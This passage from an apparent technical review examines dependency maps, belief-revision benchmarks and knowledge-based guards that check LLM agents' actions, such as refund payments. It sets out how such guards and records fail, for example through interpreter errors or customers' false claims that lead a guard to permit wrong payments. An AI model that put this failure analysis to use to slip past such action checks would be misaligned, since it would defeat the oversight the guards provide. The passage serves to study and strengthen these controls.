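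ReviseQA has 930 logic problems. Each is edited seven times, and the language model must re-evaluate a conclusion after every edit. FactConsolidation, a part of MemoryAgentBench, presents a stream of up to 18,332 numbered facts. Later entries replace 35–40% of them, and the model must give the current values. The table shows the weakest and strongest of the five language models tested.

| Test | Language model | Text only | Retrieval | Dependency map |
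|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, right after both of the first two edits | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 35.6% | 54.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 47.6% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ReviseQA, right after all seven edits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| FactConsolidation, one fact needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 46.3% | 97.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0%* | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| FactConsolidation, several facts needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
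| | GPT-4o | 6.0%* | 13.0% | 73.8% |

\* Shortest stream only.

These language models are old, but the comparison between conditions is still informative. With the map, the small Qwen model did better on ReviseQA than GPT-4o did with the text alone. The last column uses the benchmarks' structured updates, so it tests the engine without the interpreter. When GPT-4o interpreted the raw text instead, the ReviseQA scores in the table changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

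On FactConsolidation, ordinary retrieval with GPT-4o-mini scored 70.8% on questions that need one fact and 6.5% on questions that need several. Limiting the same search to current facts raised the scores to 98.0% and 22.8%. Removing outdated facts was therefore enough for the one-fact questions. For questions that need several facts, most of the gain came from a different search method, which brought the score to 71.5%. This method starts from a name in the question and follows it from fact to fact, for example from a person to a country and then to its capital.

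Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the benchmark. In 61 of the 400 harder questions, the expected answer appears to depend on a fact that the stream has replaced. For example, one expected answer is New Delhi, although a later entry changes the capital of India to Grosseto.

The third benchmark, BEAM, consists of long conversations on open-ended subjects. The map helped only on questions whose evidence included a revised statement. On those, the language models averaged 0.249 out of 1 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When none of the evidence had been revised, they averaged 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with retrieval.

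These experiments support the conclusion that a language model answers better when a program has removed outdated claims from its input, but none of them measures how often the grounding check correctly accepts or rejects a reply.

### What the logic contributes

The grounding check uses only links and labels. Neither it nor the retraction query uses the possible worlds or evaluates a formula such as K_a r. The benchmark runs could hardly have used an explicit list of worlds, because thousands of independent facts would produce far too many. The conversations that He and colleagues worked through by hand have at most 15 facts. They report no comparison of the system with and without its plausibility model, so the benchmark results are evidence for careful record-keeping but not for dynamic epistemic logic.

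A claim can also be grounded without being known. Three examples show this:

- Suppose *a* writes "perhaps the parcel has arrived" and the interpreter adds this as a hypothesis with no links. The hypothesis is active and rests on nothing else, so a reply that makes the same claim is grounded.
- Two active claims whose only links are to each other also pass. Links in both directions do occur, as with h3 and h4, although those claims have other support as well.
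- If a customer repeats a claim that someone has already refuted, the repetition enters the map as a new active claim with no link to the old one. A reply that matches the new claim is grounded.

The customer's claim is a problem for the plausibility model too. The model counts any sincere assertion as an observation, so "the parcel has arrived" is a hard update whether it comes from the warehouse or the customer. He and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the conversation the interpreter reads, but customers write part of that conversation, so a dishonest customer can lie without altering it. For a refund, the choice of update would have to depend on the source of the claim as well as its wording.

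The possible worlds matter more in the muddy children puzzle, which He and colleagues also work through by hand. In their version, Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, and then all three children say "I don't know". The paper lists these replies as three separate observations, but it ends with four worlds, which is the result of a single joint announcement.

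If the engine applied the replies one at a time, as statements about what each child knows at that moment, no worlds would be left. Once Alice says she doesn't know, Bob, who can see that Carol is clean, can conclude that he is muddy. His "I don't know" is then false, so it deletes the actual world, and Carol's reply deletes the rest. Simultaneous answers need a single update, and the eight operations don't include one.

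### When an observation turns out to be wrong

The refund case shows what happens when someone corrects an observation. Suppose the warehouse tool wrongly returns "arrived" and later sends a correction.

| Event | Operation | Worlds left | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 11, 10, 01, 00 | none |
| "eligible" | observe e | 11, 01 | e active |
| "arrived" | observe r | 11 | e and r active |
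| "correction: it has not arrived" | revise r | none | e active, r abandoned |

After the correction, the labels are right, so the grounding check rejects the reply "the parcel has arrived". But no worlds are left, so K_a(r ∧ e) is vacuously true, and a guard that evaluated it would permit the refund. The two parts of the record therefore conflict. Under the definition He and colleagues use, a plausibility model must contain at least one world, so the last row doesn't describe a valid model.

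Their rules do not prevent this. Under the conditions for observing a fact, explicit contradicting evidence triggers a revision. A revision can also consist of recording only an attack on the claim, which would leave the worlds unchanged, but the algorithm applies the hard update whenever a speaker explicitly denies the claim. In FactConsolidation, each replacement counts as an observation of the new value and a revision of the old one, so the first replacement would cause this problem in an engine that tracked the worlds. The system's answers were unaffected because they depended only on the labels.

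The paper's debugging session has a similar difficulty. The engineers reject one hypothesis, written as "if Redis has problems, logins fail", after everyone has observed that logins are failing. In the usual logical sense, this conditional is then true in every remaining world, so announcing its negation deletes them all. The paper's count of facts suggests that it treats the hypothesis as a separate fact, which avoids the contradiction, but then nothing in the plausibility model connects the hypothesis with Redis or logins.

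According to Thielscher and Son, there is no established theory of how to update an epistemic model when an agent's belief turns out to be false. This system could avoid the problem because it keeps every claim and its label. The engine could replay the events from the start without the abandoned observation, as with the carrier's withdrawn report earlier. In the refund case, that leaves 11 and 01 after the correction, so the guard blocks the payment. If the correction also counts as an observation of ¬r, only 01 remains.

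This repair would also make the possible worlds useful. If the carrier withdraws its report but the warehouse's still stands, K_a r remains true, whereas the claim would have been rejected based on the links. The engine would still have to keep messages about knowledge in their original order and would need an extra operation for facts that change.

### Whether the record matches the conversation

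He and colleagues prove guarantees about the dependency map. The check accepts a reply exactly when every claim it rests on is active or resolved, the retraction query finds exactly the claims with a chain of links to the withdrawn one, and no active claim has a recorded attack against it. These guarantees cover only what is in the map. For example, if the interpreter adds both "arrived" and "in transit" as observations without noticing that they conflict, both stay active and the map still counts as free of conflict.

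The researchers tested the interpreter on the 13-turn debugging session. On four key turns, a claim's label changes or a new possibility comes up. In the table, F1 combines the share of assigned operations that were right with the share of right operations that the interpreter found, and a perfect score is 1. An exact match means the interpreter assigned exactly the right set of operations to a turn. The prompt contained full definitions and a summary of the map's current state at six points.

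| Interpreter | F1, all turns | Exact match, all turns | F1, key turns | Exact match, key turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.91 | 63% | 0.83 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 52% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 32% | 0.56 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 29% | 0.47 | 0% |

All four had lower scores on the key turns, where an error does the most damage to the map. That did not always happen in a second conversation, about the design of a document editor, where Claude Sonnet 4 with definitions only got 75% of the key turns exactly right and 63% of all turns. Each conversation has four key turns, and each interpreter ran five times, so these percentages are rough. Newer language models may do better. The scores also cover only the choice of operation, and an interpreter could choose the right one but attach it to the wrong claim or omit a link.

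GPT-4o was much more accurate as an interpreter on the benchmarks. It removed a premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA edits that required this, probably because those edits state plainly what has changed. In the debugging session, by contrast, Alice begins to support a hypothesis and then notices, halfway through her turn, that the error code contradicts it.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when links are missing. Their system, Tether, gives an agent a memory of earlier checks on items such as software libraries. Requiring every link to hold is right in this case, because an item passes only if everything it depends on passes. When someone revokes a signing key, the program marks the "passed" results that depended on it as unsettled, and the agent is supposed to check those items again before publishing them.

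With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of a failure in something they depended on. With Tether it published 0.3%. In these tests, the conversation mentioned each dependency along with the result of the check. When some dependencies came up in separate sessions, the outcome varied with the links:

| Links for the unsafe item | Items published |
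|---|---|
| complete | 1 of 370 |
| at least one missing | 40 of 81 |

A weaker language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30% of such items even with Tether, but never one that the memory had marked as unsettled. All 411 of these mistakes came from errors in the record, where the same model had earlier failed to enter either a link or the original failure.

### A guard that evaluates knowledge

Nasiri and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper, give the possible worlds a direct role in deciding what an agent may do. An action passes through three components:

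1. The language model reads the latest observation, retrieved documents and a summary of the current state, and proposes an action in a fixed format.
2. The guard evaluates the action's precondition, a formula about knowledge. It uses the exact state held by a symbolic core, not the summary that the language model read.
3. If the formula holds, the core records the action and computes the next state. If it doesn't, the state stays the same and the guard reports which condition failed.

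A human reviewer can authorise a different action or change a rule, but cannot make a false formula count as true. The design also requires the guard's decision and the core's update to use the same version of the state, so that the state does not change between them.

The formal part of the paper covers agents who exchange secrets in pairs. Each agent starts with one secret, and after a call both agents have every secret that either had before. An agent sees only its own calls and what it learned from them. In the paper's example, *a* proposes to call *b* on the condition that *a* does not yet have *b*'s secret. The guard permits the first call and denies a second because *a* already has the secret by then.

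Suppose the agents are *a*, *b*, the warehouse *w* and the eligibility service *s*. In its first call, *b* talks to *w* and ends up with the secrets of *a*, *b* and *w*, but not that of *s*. The warehouse must have received *a*'s secret from *a* directly, because *s* would have passed on its own secret too. So *b* knows that *a* has the warehouse's secret, although *a* and *b* have never spoken. A dependency map contains this conclusion only if someone adds it explicitly.

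Such reasoning can be hard to automate. Because *b* cannot see calls between the others, infinitely many sequences of calls fit what it has seen, and a program cannot go through them one by one. Krzysztof Apt and Dominik Wojtczak had already proved that a program can nevertheless decide a limited set of formulas about such calls. Nasiri and colleagues translate their guard's formulas into that set, which shows that the guard can always reach a decision, under these restrictions:

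- The plain facts concern only who has which secret.
- A knowledge operator can apply to plain facts, but not to another knowledge operator.
- The formulas contain no probabilities and no common knowledge.
- Each agent starts with only its own secret, and every sequence of calls is possible.

The result gives no limit on how long a decision might take.

The shop's rule that *b* may pay only if it knows that *a* has checked on the parcel fits these restrictions. It becomes "*b* knows that *a* has the warehouse's secret", which needs only one knowledge operator. The refund guard K_a(r ∧ e) does not fit, because the formulas describe who has a secret but not what it is. A guard written in these formulas could require *a* to consult the warehouse and the eligibility service before paying, but it would also permit the refund after the warehouse had answered "in transit".

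The architecture has three types of communication: calls, messages and announcements. Only calls have a formal meaning, because earlier work had already defined exactly what a call changes and what each agent sees of it. For free-form messages and announcements, Nasiri and colleagues write that a designer would also need:

- a language for the content;
- rules for who receives a message and who can observe it;
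- a policy on truth and ambiguity;
- exact preconditions and update rules.

They leave these questions open instead of inventing answers. Event models can express who observes a message and when it can occur, and soft updates can allow for doubt about whether it is true. The language and the treatment of ambiguous text are harder to settle in advance. He et al.'s eight operations are one attempt, but their worked examples assume that everyone hears every utterance.

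Nasiri and colleagues report no test of an implementation and say their experiments are still under way. They prove that if the guard permits a call, the call's precondition holds in the formal state, which follows from how they define the guard. They point out that this result applies to a real system only if the program's state, parser and rules match the formal ones.

### Where errors can still enter

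Keeping the record outside the language model lets the program check the agent's actions even if the model's own beliefs are wrong. But the model may still reason incorrectly from the record. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o received the current premises from the dependency map and still answered correctly after all seven edits in only 35% of the problems. The program would therefore have to check the agent's messages as well as its payments to prevent false promises to customers.

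Training might bring the language model's conclusions closer to the specification. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning made language models much better at judging which conclusions still hold when someone withdraws a reason, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of problem. For now, a record with a guard is a more dependable way to control a payment than training.

But the record is only as good as the interpretation that produces it. In the refund case, an interpreter could go wrong in several ways that none of the proofs cover:

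| Error | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| It treats the customer's claim as an observation. | The guard permits a refund for a parcel in transit. |
| It attaches the warehouse's result to another order. | The guard permits the wrong refund. |
| It misses a correction from the warehouse. | The withdrawn report continues to justify payments. |
| It omits a link from "refund due" to "arrived". | "Refund due" survives when the warehouse withdraws its report. |
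| It matches the agent's reply to the wrong claim. | An unsupported reply passes the check. |

Interpretation is also by far the most computationally intensive step. The interpreter in He and colleagues' system used 96,600 tokens to process a stream of about 6,000, whereas a retraction query took less than a microsecond. They estimate that having a language model reread the whole stream for each question would use as many tokens after about 16 questions.

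The size of this burden depends on the rule. The refund guard needs two facts, and both can come from tools that return a status in a fixed field. A short program can read those fields and check the order number, and the interpreter can limit everything the customer writes to soft updates. Reading fixed fields isn't enough for a rule about what two agents have agreed in a free-form conversation, because the interpreter must first work out what they agreed.
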